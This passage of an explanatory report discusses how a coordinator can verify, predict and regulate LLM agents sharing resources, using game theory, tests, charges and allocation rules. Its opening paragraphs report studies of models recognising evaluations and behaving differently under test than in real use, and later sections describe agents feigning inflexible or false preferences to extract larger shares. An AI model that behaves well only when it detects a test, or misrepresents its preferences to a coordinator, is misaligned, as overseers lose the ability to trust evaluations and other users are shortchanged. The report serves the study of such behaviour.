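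*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls this prompted awareness, which shows what a model can recognize when asked. Unprompted awareness, where the model itself raises the possibility of a test, can be much rarer. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, looked for signs that ten models recognized a test and changed their behavior to pass it, and found them in only 0.34% of reasoning records from strategic scenarios. But a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes of the model Beam. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

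These measurements don't show whether recognizing a test changes how much of a resource an agent takes. To find out, the coordinator needs to measure the evaluation differential, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines as the difference in a model's behavior on the same task between conditions it recognizes as a test and conditions that resemble real use. The coordinator can build the realistic conditions from its own logs, preferably logs from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that some models' records look more like real use than other models' records do, whichever model judges them.

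### Changing the model or its instructions

A new model can bring a very different strategy, even when its owner sees it as a routine upgrade. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models cooperated at rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, and GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. But Zúñiga Bolívar found that Claude 4.6 was almost indistinguishable from its predecessor, and that models differed more between providers than between generations. Instructions can also affect an agent's strategy, as the strategies for "collective" and "altruistic" showed earlier.

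Sometimes the owner has to change models because the provider withdraws the old one. Providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests. The owner may also not know about a change. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider can covertly substitute a cheaper model, or send requests to a different version when demand is high. The coordinator may see the agent's behavior change suddenly with no matching change in the resource or the other agents.

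### Situations the test left out

An agent with the same strategy can behave differently when its surroundings change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model called Phi cooperated about as often as people when it kept the same partner, but not when partners were shuffled. In the diners' game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order a cheap meal when the Claude agents announced cheap ones, but they ordered expensive ones anyway. A test with five Llama agents would not have revealed this.

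The information agents have can also change how they behave. In early runs of the sustainability game, attacks almost tripled when agents could see their neighbors' holdings. When agents could also see how much of a large biosphere remained, they preserved 57% of it instead of 73%.

To detect this problem, a coordinator can compare each action with what the declared strategy would do in the same situation. For example, an agent whose declared strategy is to hold back only if at least half the group did so in the previous round may hold back 80% of the time among restrained agents and almost never among heavy users, while following that strategy exactly. If the strategy involves no chance, a single action that contradicts it shows that the agent has departed from it.

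### How many rounds a check needs

If the declaration gives only a rate, the check has to be statistical. Suppose an agent declared that it would show restraint in 80% of rounds but actually does so in 60%. The coordinator wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an agent that keeps to 80%, and an 80% chance of catching this one. If the rounds are independent, the number required is approximately

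*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 28.6,

or 29 rounds. The factors 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The coordinator flags the agent if it shows restraint in 19 or fewer of the 29 rounds. By exact calculation, this catches the 60% agent 79% of the time. If the agent's true rate were 70%, the check would need about 109 rounds, and at 75% about 419.

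Rounds in a repeated game usually aren't independent, because agents react to one another and to a stock that earlier choices have changed. Suppose an agent holds back 90% of the time after a restrained round and 40% of the time after an unrestrained one. It still averages 80%, but its choices come in streaks, so each new round adds less information. The correlation *r* between one round and the next is 0.5, which multiplies the required number by about

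(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*) = 3.

The check now needs about 87 rounds. If the coordinator stopped at 29 rounds, it would wrongly flag this agent about 15% of the time. In the extreme case, an agent chooses restraint or heavy use once and sticks with it for the whole game, so the coordinator needs 29 separate games.

Observing more rounds of the same game can't correct for a strategy that changes from round to round. In the diners' game, groups of Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% in later rounds. In a game where at least one agent must volunteer to bear a cost, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to 33–38% by the fifth. The coordinator should therefore compare rounds from the same stage of play, whether early or late.

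### Estimating goals from recorded choices

If an agent's goals are stable, they may predict its behavior in untested situations. Inverse game theory is a way to infer the goals that would explain an agent's actions. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes the standard version, which finds payoffs that would make the observed strategies a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose an agent in the four-player public goods game values each unit that others receive at *w* times a unit of its own. With a growth factor of 2, the agent loses 0.5 for each unit it contributes, and the others gain 1.5 in total. In a single round it contributes if 1.5*w* is more than 0.5, so *w* must be above 0.33. With a growth factor of 1.2, it loses 0.7 and the others gain 0.9, so *w* must be above 0.78. An agent that contributes in the first case but not the second has a *w* between 0.33 and 0.78.

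In a repeated game, a completely selfish agent might make the same choices as a less selfish one because it expects others to retaliate if it stops contributing. If the agents know which round is last, their choices in that round can distinguish the two, because the completely selfish agent no longer has a reason to contribute. The method can also attribute an agent's errors to its goals, for example by treating poor planning as indifference to the future. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by estimating preferences and errors together.

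Logs may contain too little variety to narrow the possibilities. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) proposes that the coordinator create variety by offering agents payments, then watch how they respond. If an agent in the single-round game starts to contribute at a bonus of 0.2, it must value the benefit to others at the remaining 0.3, which makes *w* 0.2. This approach assumes that agents learn from experience, but not that they are already in equilibrium. An agent that suspects the purpose of the payments could hold out for a larger bonus.

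### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent act through submitted code | The owner discloses the code and the agent loses flexibility | Whether the rule suits a new situation, or whether the owner also uses another account |
| Register the model version and instructions | Owners must report every change | A provider's unannounced change, or new behavior from an unchanged agent |
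| Repeat the test after changes | Computing time and delays | Changes nobody reports, or good behavior limited to tests |
| Estimate goals from logged choices | Long, varied logs and possibly payments | Differences between goals that lead to the same logged choices |

Code gives the strongest assurance, because the coordinator can run exactly the program it tested. The code would also expose an owner who falsely claims that an agent will never back down. Code needn't be hard to understand. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), readers used plain-language descriptions of 100 strategy programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict the programs' moves, and were right in all 755 situations sampled. Those programs were written in a special language for strategies, so ordinary software may be harder to describe.

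Registration takes less work, and it needn't reveal private instructions, because the owner can submit a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. To detect a provider's changes to the model, someone has to monitor the model itself. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of a model's text from different dates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of additional training, but only if the provider reveals the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. A coordinator that sees only an agent's requests to a resource can't use either method, so the owner or an independent auditor would have to do the monitoring.

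Repeated tests also produce false alarms. If a coordinator tests an agent every month at a 5% significance threshold, an agent that keeps exactly to its declaration has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. A first failure is therefore a better reason to run a longer test than to impose a penalty.

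## Predicting which agents owners will choose

All these checks concern agents already deployed, but owners can replace their agents at any time. The best replacement depends on which agents the other owners are running. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) play one another in five games. Llama 3.3 70B came first in a game where two firms decide how much to produce. It came second to last in Chicken, where a player gains by standing firm if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way.

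Owners won't necessarily move to the largest model they can afford. Across the five games, model size correlated only weakly with payoff (0.37), and with running costs included the correlation was negative (−0.54). Switching to another size of the same model can also change the strategy completely. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds of Chicken, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

### The agent-design game

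*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) treats the owners' choice as a game, called the agent-design game. Each owner picks one of the available agents, each a combination of model, instructions, tools and training. An owner's payoff is its expected benefit when all the chosen agents interact, minus the cost of its own agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz predict that the owners will reach a Nash equilibrium.

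In the main example, two owners deploy agents to negotiate a contract. Each owner chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and owner 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell of the table gives owner 1's payoff, then owner 2's.

| Owner 2's choice | Owner 1: expensive | Owner 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Expensive + tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
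| Cheap + tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Owner 1 does better with the cheap model in every row, and owner 2 does best with the cheap model and the tool in both columns. These choices are therefore the only equilibrium, and they give each owner 3.90, a total of 7.80. Both owners would do better if they chose expensive models without the tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23.

If owner 2 already has an expensive model, owner 1 loses money by upgrading. The upgrade costs owner 1 an extra 2.40 and makes the deal worth 3.45 more, but owner 1 keeps only about half of the deal's value. The tool costs 0.91 and adds just 0.24 to the value of a deal between two cheap models, so it is worth buying only because it raises owner 2's share from 45% to 53%.

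If the coordinator bans the tool, both owners choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total of 8.47 is the highest in the table, but owner 2 is 0.05 worse off than before. Owner 1 gains 0.72 and could easily compensate owner 2. If the coordinator bans the cheap models instead, owner 2 adds the tool to its expensive model and the total falls to 7.46. A coordinator therefore has to solve the game that a ban would create before imposing it.

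Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, and some of the margins are tiny. Owner 1, for example, gains only 0.01 when both owners move from the equilibrium to expensive models. The example shows that individually sensible choices can be collectively bad, but not how often this happens. Real owners may also be drawn the other way, toward stronger models. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, more capable agents increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker agents. An owner with a weak agent therefore has a reason to upgrade, even if the upgrade costs more than it adds to the joint gains.

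A coordinator can also influence the choice without a ban. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two owners must each choose a message format for their agents. If both choose free text, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats differ, each loses 2. The coordinator promises each owner a bonus of 8 if it chooses free text and the other chooses the structured format. With this promise, free text is the better choice for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and the coordinator never pays the bonus. This works only if the owners believe that the coordinator would pay.

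A joint recommendation would be fairer. The coordinator tosses a coin to choose a format and recommends it to both owners. Neither owner gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each gets 4 on average. The coordinator can also control what information owners get. For example, a platform that knows what users want can tell owners enough to make their agents suit users on average, while giving them different hints so that the agents don't all end up alike.

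### A case study with bargaining models

Madmon and Tennenholtz then replaced the invented payoffs with data from bargaining between LLM agents. Two owners, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them. The agents take turns making offers, starting with Alice's. The payoffs are averages over many market conditions, which differ in how much the agents lose by delaying, what they know and how long they can bargain.

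If the platform doesn't restrict which models owners can choose, the only equilibrium has Claude 3.5 Sonnet bargaining for Alice and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Bob, with a total payoff of about 0.073. The total rises by about 11% if the platform offers only Gemini models and excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Gemini 1.5 Flash stays in the catalog, there is a second equilibrium in which both owners choose it, and the total is lower than with no restriction.

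Vouchers did better. The platform draws a pair of models at random from a fixed distribution, recommends one to each owner, and, for some pairs, gives vouchers if both owners comply. This raises the total by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total, so the net gain is about 20%.

The case study treats the recorded averages as exact, although the 11% gain is a difference of only about 0.008. A new set of bargaining games could change the gain or move the equilibrium to another pair of models. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognize that intervention can discourage innovation or harm people outside the game, such as the maker of a banned tool. They suggest requiring that intervention leave no owner worse off. The tool ban would not meet this requirement unless owner 1 compensated owner 2.

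### Building the payoff table from simulations

For a real system, nobody can hand the coordinator a payoff table. Empirical game-theoretic analysis constructs one from simulations. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace it to work around 2000 on automated markets with competing pricing and bidding programs. Applied to owners' agents, it works as follows:

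1. List the candidate agents, including those in use and those that owners are likely to consider.
2. Simulate every mix of candidates. If all owners have the same options and payoffs, only the number using each candidate matters. Four owners with three candidates then have 15 possible mixes, not 81.
3. Average each candidate's payoff in each mix over many runs and enter it in a table.
4. Solve the table for equilibria.
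5. Search for a new agent that would do better against the equilibrium than the agents already in it. If there is one, add it, simulate the new mixes and solve again.

Suppose two owners share a connection for 20 rounds. In each round their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where cooperating means holding back. The coordinator starts with two candidates. The "matcher" plays tit for tat, and the "heavy user" never holds back. Simulating the pairs gives these totals, with owner 1's payoff first:

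| Owner 1's agent | Owner 2: matcher | Owner 2: heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | 60, 60 | 19, 23 |
| Heavy user | 23, 19 | 20, 20 |

In two equilibria, both owners choose the same agent with certainty, either a matcher or a heavy user. The coordinator then finds a new candidate, a matcher that always uses the connection heavily in round 20. This agent earns 61 against an ordinary matcher, so two ordinary matchers are no longer an equilibrium. If both owners switch to the new agent, they get 58 each, but an agent that uses the connection heavily in the last two rounds earns 59 against the new one. After 19 such additions, the only equilibrium outcome left is heavy use in every round.

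Each of these additions gains its owner only 1 unit, though. Wellman and colleagues call the most that any player could gain by switching alone "regret". The matcher pair's regret is 0 in the table and 1 after the first addition, which is less than 2% of what each owner earns. A coordinator that reports only exact equilibria would conclude that cooperation is impossible here, but also reporting regret would show that owners have very little reason to leave the cooperative pair.

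Researchers have applied the method to the Trading Agent Competition, for which independent teams wrote programs to trade in simulated markets. It helped explain the bouts of ruinous price cutting in the 2003 supply-chain contest. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM agents that negotiate how to divide a set of items, treating each model as one candidate.

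With 64 owners and ten candidates there are about 97 billion mixes, so the coordinator has to use the results so far to decide which to simulate next. LLMs can help search for new candidates. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a version of the loop in which an LLM writes each new strategy as a program.

### Letting an LLM build the game

An LLM can also do the earlier steps, with mixed results. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 years of irrigation and fishing in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. Nine farming households live along the river, and each decides every year how many fields to irrigate. The water a household takes no longer reaches the households downstream or the fish in the lake at the river's end.

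The researchers compared four ways of modeling the households' decisions:

- Fixed rules in ordinary code choose for each household.
- An LLM plays each household and chooses directly.
- An LLM works out from a written description which games the households are playing, then chooses a strategy in each.
- A human expert corrects the games that the LLM proposes, and a mathematical solver finds the equilibrium.

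When the LLM did everything, it usually reduced irrigation to a choice between "high" and "low". It never treated "low" as zero fields, so households that could no longer afford to plant kept paying for irrigation and fell deep into debt. The expert's version allowed any whole number of fields from zero to ten. It still predicted a tragedy of the commons, in which the three households furthest upstream grew rich and the other six were in debt by year ten, but the debts stayed small.

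The expert's version was also the only one in which the researchers tried a tax, which rose with the number of fields that neighboring households irrigated. With a moderate tax, every household both farmed and fished, and the poorest had about 4,000 units of money after 100 years. Without the tax, the poorest household was about 250 in debt. Telling LLM households to be altruistic helped much less. When the model gpt-oss-20b chose strategies in the LLM-built games, the poorest household ended up about 3,100 in debt when households were told to be altruistic, compared with about 900 when they were told to be selfish.

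This comparison favors the tax because the solver makes households respond exactly as the theory assumes. The study didn't test whether LLM households would respond that way. Its more useful result for predicting owners' choices is that the list of options left out zero, the sensible choice, and no amount of simulation could have corrected that omission.

### How better-paid choices spread

An equilibrium is where owners might end up, but the calculation doesn't show how they get there or how long it takes. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, starts from the current mix of agents and lets better-paid choices spread. In each generation, an agent's share of the population changes according to

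new share = old share × (agent's average payoff / population's average payoff).

Suppose 10% of owners start with the matcher and 90% with the heavy user, and they meet in random pairs. Matchers earn 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 19 = 23.1 on average, heavy users earn 20.3, and the population average is 20.58. If each agent's share grows in proportion to its earnings relative to that average, the matchers' share rises to 10% × 23.1/20.58 = 11.2% in the next generation. It passes half in the ninth generation. Matchers die out only if they start below 1 in 38, or about 2.6%. Predicting which of the table's two equilibria the owners will reach therefore requires knowing the starting mix as well as the payoffs.

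Replicator dynamics also helps predict how agents with a very small advantage spread. If 1% of a population of matchers is replaced with agents that defect in the last round, the new agents take about 275 generations to reach half the population. A generation has no fixed length, so the coordinator would have to estimate it from how often owners switch agents.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 steps of this process on six LLM agents, each told to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the score in one-round games fell from 0.07 for an equal mix of agents to 0.02 after the 1,000 steps, because the process drove out the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o. When the same partners played repeatedly, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. It also approached 1 when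 agents could delegate to a mediator or sign contracts about payments. Pressure to choose agents that earn more points can therefore help or hurt cooperation, depending on the rules.

The same experiments show why a ranking of today's agents can mislead. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the equal mix but the second-lowest in the final one, so an owner who chose it from the first ranking would have done poorly once others had switched too.

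Replicator dynamics can't introduce an agent that nobody uses, because a share of zero stays at zero. Willis and colleagues avoided this in their imitation experiment by having users occasionally switch agents at random. A coordinator can also include random switches, but only to agents on its list.

### Well-meaning owners whose agents fail together

Even owners who want a fair outcome can choose agents that clash. Suppose agents A and B share a machine that only one can use at a time. An hour is worth 6 to A's owner and 2 to B's, and if both agents claim the same hour, neither gets it. One fair rule is to take equal turns, which gives the owners averages of 3 and 1 per hour. Another is to equalize the owners' benefits by giving B three of every four hours, so that each owner averages 1.5. Either rule is an equilibrium if both agents follow it, because neither agent gains by claiming an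 hour that the other will claim.

If A's developer picks equal turns and B's developer picks equal benefit, A's agent may claim hours 1 and 3 while B's claims hours 2, 3 and 4. They clash in hour 3, and each treats the other's claim to that hour as unfair. If both also punish unfairness by claiming every hour from then on, nobody uses the machine again. This is an equilibrium-selection problem. Each developer could have tested their agent against copies of that agent and never seen a clash.

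*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar problem with a board game. Without communicating, two players each assign every disc to one player or the other, and both receive a penalty for any disc on which they disagree. With five discs there are 32 ways to agree, all of them equilibria. When paired with recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative player. Because its partners were people, this result is little evidence about how models from two developers would coordinate with each other.

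Agents can also fail because they start with different beliefs about something they can't observe. This is called a prior-selection problem. Suppose agent A can threaten to flood a service unless agent B hands over access worth 20. B would lose 100 in the flood, and A would be hurt as well. B doesn't know whether A is bound to carry out the threat, so it gives in only if it thinks the chance that A is bound is above 20%. A is bound, but it makes the threat only if it expects B to give in. If A assumes that B's estimate is 30% when it is 10%, A makes the threat, B refuses, and the flood hurts both.

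If both agents had used the same estimate, there would have been no flood. If both had used 10%, A would have expected B to refuse and made no threat. If both had used 30%, B would have given in, which is bad for B but avoids the larger loss. Standard game theory assumes that agents share starting beliefs, but separately built agents have no particular reason to.

Owners can deal with both problems before deployment by agreeing on a rule for sharing and on a formula that turns jointly observed data into a probability. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would work less well, because B gains by understating its estimate.

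### Noisy payoffs and imperfect choices

The same pair of LLM agents can produce a different result each time a simulation is run. Mammadli and colleagues found that going beyond about 150 runs per pair did not increase the share of differences between models that they could detect. Ten candidates make 55 pairs, counting each model against itself, so even a table for two owners needs about 8,250 runs. Even then, some candidates may remain indistinguishable. In Colonel Blotto, for example, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, all ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100.

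Small gains take many more runs to detect. If payoffs in the 20-round game had a standard deviation of 5 units across runs, the coordinator would need about 390 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-unit gain from defecting in the last round. With fewer runs, it could easily report that cooperation is stable when it isn't. But owners face the same difficulty and usually have less data, so a gain that the coordinator can barely detect may not affect their choices much.

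Owners may also miss larger gains. Mammadli and colleagues tested automatic selectors that choose a model for each round and learn from the results. The best of them, Thompson sampling, picks each model about as often as that model seems likely to be the best. In the production game, it scored 47.7 out of 100 for payoff and running cost combined, compared with 80.7 for a selector that was given the opponent's model and full records of earlier games. It also did worse than using the best single model throughout. Versions designed for opponents that change did no better. An owner who chooses by trial and error could therefore stay far from the best response that an equilibrium assumes, even without brand loyalty or switching costs.

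If owners register their model versions, a coordinator can measure how they choose. It can forecast each agent's share for the next three months, compare the forecast with the register, and adjust how strongly owners respond to payoffs in its forecasting model. When a new AI model is released, the coordinator needs a new payoff table, because the old one has no payoffs for that model.

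## Setting limits and charges from the strategies learned

A coordinator that can predict how agents will respond to a rule can choose the rule with that response in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a course of action, and the followers see it and then do what suits them. The coordinator goes through the rules it could announce, works out what the agents would do under each, and picks

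the rule *r* that maximizes *W*(*r*, *s*(*r*)),

where *s*(*r*) is the set of strategies the agents use under rule *r*, and *W* is the result the coordinator cares about, such as everyone's total benefit over a year. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, write the problem of setting taxes in this form and assume that each worker responds in the way that is best for that worker. A coordinator that has learned the agents' actual strategies doesn't need this assumption. It can run the submitted programs, or simulate the LLM agents, under each rule and see what happens, mistakes included.

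In the fishing lake from the simulation tests, a full stock of 100 tons supports a catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 for each of five agents. Suppose tests show that three agents obey any quota, while the other two take 15 tons each regardless. With a quota of 10, the total catch is 60 and the fish run out in the third month. The coordinator has to allow for the 30 tons those two will take, so it solves 3*q* + 30 = 50 and sets the quota at about 6.7 tons.

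### The advantage of seeming inflexible

This quota is the best response to the strategies the coordinator learned, but it rewards the wrong agents. An agent the coordinator believes is inflexible gets 15 tons, while an obedient one gets 6.7. The table shows what happens over 12 months as more agents insist on 15 tons and the coordinator cuts the quota for the rest.

| Agents that insist on 15 tons | Monthly quota for the others | Year's catch of an insistent agent | Year's catch of an obedient agent |
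|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 120 |
| 1 | 8.75 | 180 | 105 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 180 | 80 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 180 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | – | 25 | – |

Four insistent agents take 60 tons a month even if the fifth takes nothing, so the lake collapses. But in every row, an obedient agent gains by becoming insistent, even when its switch causes the collapse (40 tons instead of 30). If all five owners act on this, each ends the year with 25 tons instead of 120.

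The same weakness affects other systems that learn how followers behave and then commit to a plan. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a ranger who can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time. When prices are high for the wildlife in area 1, a successful raid is worth 3 to a poacher there and 1/3 in area 2. At other times, a successful raid on either area is worth 1. A poacher who is caught always loses 1. When prices are high, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average of 0. At other times, the ranger should divide the time equally. If prices are high but the poacher consistently acts as if they were not, the ranger therefore patrols area 1 only half the time, and the poacher averages 1 by raiding it.

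Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that a follower can always compute which false preferences to imitate to get the best or nearly the best result, and that the gain relative to honest behavior has no upper limit. In a version of their example adapted to a shared service, a free request is worth 1 to an agent, a charged request is worth nothing, and going elsewhere is worth 0.1. The coordinator earns most by charging 90% of the time, which leaves the agent with 0.1 on average. If the agent always behaves as though going elsewhere were worth 0.9, the coordinator learns to charge only 10% of the time, and the agent gets nine times as much.

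Deception can occasionally help both sides. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Gan and colleagues describe, a follower who pretends to prefer mutual cooperation reassures the leader, who then commits to it, and both end up better off. On the lake, though, each false claim leaves fewer fish for the agents that obey.

### Taking the advantage away

The coordinator could charge agents for any catch above their share. Suppose each agent is entitled to 10 tons and pays the value of one ton for every ton above that, and the coordinator gives the money to the agents whose quotas it had to cut. The two insistent agents each pay for 5 tons, and the other three, who are each 3.3 tons short, receive the value of 3.3 tons. All five end up with the equivalent of 10 tons, so an obedient agent no longer gains by insisting on 15, and it would lose if the charge were any higher. The charge doesn't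 stop an agent that really can't adjust, so four such agents would still cause the lake to collapse, but it gives their owners a reason to replace them.

The coordinator could also read the agent's code, which exposes a false claim that the agent can't take less. This doesn't help if the owner deliberately deploys an agent that can't take less, because the claim is then true. Testing the agent's behavior is even weaker, since Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can gain from false responses while keeping them consistent with one another.

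The simplest response is to give every owner the same limit, whatever strategy their agent declares. This is easier to enforce for an online service than for a lake, because the service can refuse any request over the limit. If it answers ten requests a minute from each owner, an agent that sends 15 gets no more than one that sends ten. The learned strategies are still useful for choosing the limit. For example, if agents retry immediately after a refusal, the limit has to leave spare capacity for the retries.

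Treating everyone alike gives worse results when agents differ. In the poaching example, a ranger who uses a single patrol plan against both kinds of poacher averages a payoff of 0. Gan and colleagues find a pair of plans that averages almost 0.25. Against a poacher who acts like the low-price kind, the ranger patrols area 1 just over half the time. A real low-price poacher then prefers to raid area 2, and an impostor would have to take a loss by raiding it too to stay convincing. A coordinator could similarly offer owners a choice between the basic entitlement and a larger one at a price that only owners with a real need would accept, much as the truthful auctions do.

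Finding the best such menu is computationally hard in general, even approximately. But Gan and colleagues show that the problem becomes tractable if the leader can choose at random among plans and makes honesty each follower's best option.

### A charge that makes contributing worthwhile

In the public goods game with *n* agents and a growth factor of *k*, a contributed unit returns only *k*/*n* to its contributor, so free-riding gains an agent

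1 − *k*/*n*.

With *k* = 2, an agent gains 0.5 by free-riding in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. A charge larger than this gain makes contributing the better choice, whatever the others do. For example, if the charge is 0.6 in a group of 4 and the other three contribute, an agent gets 2 by contributing and 1.5 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.9 by free-riding. In a group of 64, an agent would still gain 0.37 by free-riding under the same charge. If the coordinator detects only half of all free-riding, it has to double the charge.

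If the charge deters every agent, nobody pays it and its exact level doesn't matter. But on a real service, some heavy use is worth more to the agent's owner than the harm it does to others, and a very high charge would stop that use too. A charge equal to the harm avoids this. When an agent in a group of four keeps its unit, the other three lose 1.5 in total, so a charge of 1.5 deters ordinary free-riding but lets an owner with an unusually valuable use pay to go ahead.

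The calculation only helps with agents that respond to payoffs. A fixed program that always defects would pay the charge in all 20 rounds and keep defecting. The charge could still have an effect if the program's owner saw the lower earnings and chose another agent. In Willis and colleagues' imitation experiment, users copied others who earned more, so a charge on free-riding would presumably have shifted them toward collective agents. Willis and colleagues didn't test a charge, but they conclude that services with large groups need supporting institutions, such as structural limits on what agents can do.

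LLM agents may also ignore payoffs when they have a role to play. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had agents act as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs favored pollution. Agents given a description of their role's motives almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they could see the full payoff table. Removing the descriptions alone didn't bring any model to that outcome. When the agents could also see the payoff table, two Qwen models reached it in 65–90% of cases, while a Llama model behaved much the same in every condition.

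In another scenario, a carbon tax of $200 per ton makes pollution unprofitable. Agents with role descriptions could make such a tax look effective in a simulation even if they would have chosen clean production without it. A coordinator should therefore simulate every charge by running the same scenario with and without it, changing nothing else. The four models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

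Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, raises a related doubt after testing six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in a ten-round public goods game. The agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that they recall a habit for a type of game instead of working out the incentives of the particular game. Such an agent might react to the existence of a charge but not to the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, which determines whether free-riding is profitable in a group of four. This is a working draft about one older model family, and Teo cites a broader benchmark in which 25 models did switch to defection in the last round. The coordinator can check whether its own agents respond to the size of a charge by testing them with charges just above and just below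 the calculated level.

### Allocation rules found by machine learning

When the responses are too complicated for a formula, a coordinator can let a program search for a good rule by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, did this for groups of four people who shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, an allocator divides units from the pool among the players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200. If the allocator hands out all 200, the players have to return 143 to refill the pool, so they can keep an average of about 14 each.

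The researchers first recorded people playing under simple rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. The allocator then practiced on these simulated players, and its score was the total they kept. Finally, 160 new groups of people played 40 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Forty groups played under the learned allocator and 40 under each of three fixed rules. In the table, the Gini coefficient measures inequality in what players kept, and 0 means everyone kept the same amount.

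| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Shares in proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% | almost 0.4 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Equal shares let free-riders live off the others. Proportional shares permanently excluded anyone who once returned nothing, because a player with no units has nothing to return. The learned allocator typically cut such players off for one to five rounds and then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also divided the units more equally when the pool was fuller. Under the learned allocator, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best fixed rule on this measure. It improved much less on keeping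 everyone in the game, scoring 36% compared with 30% for the half-and-half rule.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the allocator. If the pool holds *R* units, the coordinator divides a fraction

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The equal part is 100% when the pool is full, 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 and less than 1% at 150. In a second experiment, this rule did as well as the learned allocator on the total and better on equality. A retrained allocator later beat it on the total but not on equality. Players judged the simple rule to be fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it again. A coordinator may therefore get most of the benefit of machine learning by using it to discover a rule that owners can read.

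A readable rule is also easier for an agent to exploit. Suppose three players each return 40 of their 50 units. A fourth that knows the formula can return 23, which is just enough to fill the pool. The next round's shares are equal again, so the fourth player keeps 27 units every round while the others keep 10. The total is as high as it can be, but the rule never penalizes the fourth player, because it distinguishes between players only when the pool falls below 200. People could do this too, but software agents could calculate the minimum exactly every time.

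Karten and colleagues used a language model both to set tax rates and to play the workers who paid them. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, played 100 workers with occupations and incomes drawn from US census data, and each worker chose how many hours to work. A planner running on the same model adjusted the tax rates in seven income brackets, and the revenue went back to all workers in equal shares. The planner's final rates raised the study's measure of welfare by 93% over the US federal rates of 2024. The researchers raised it by 114% when they searched systematically for improvements to the planner's rates.

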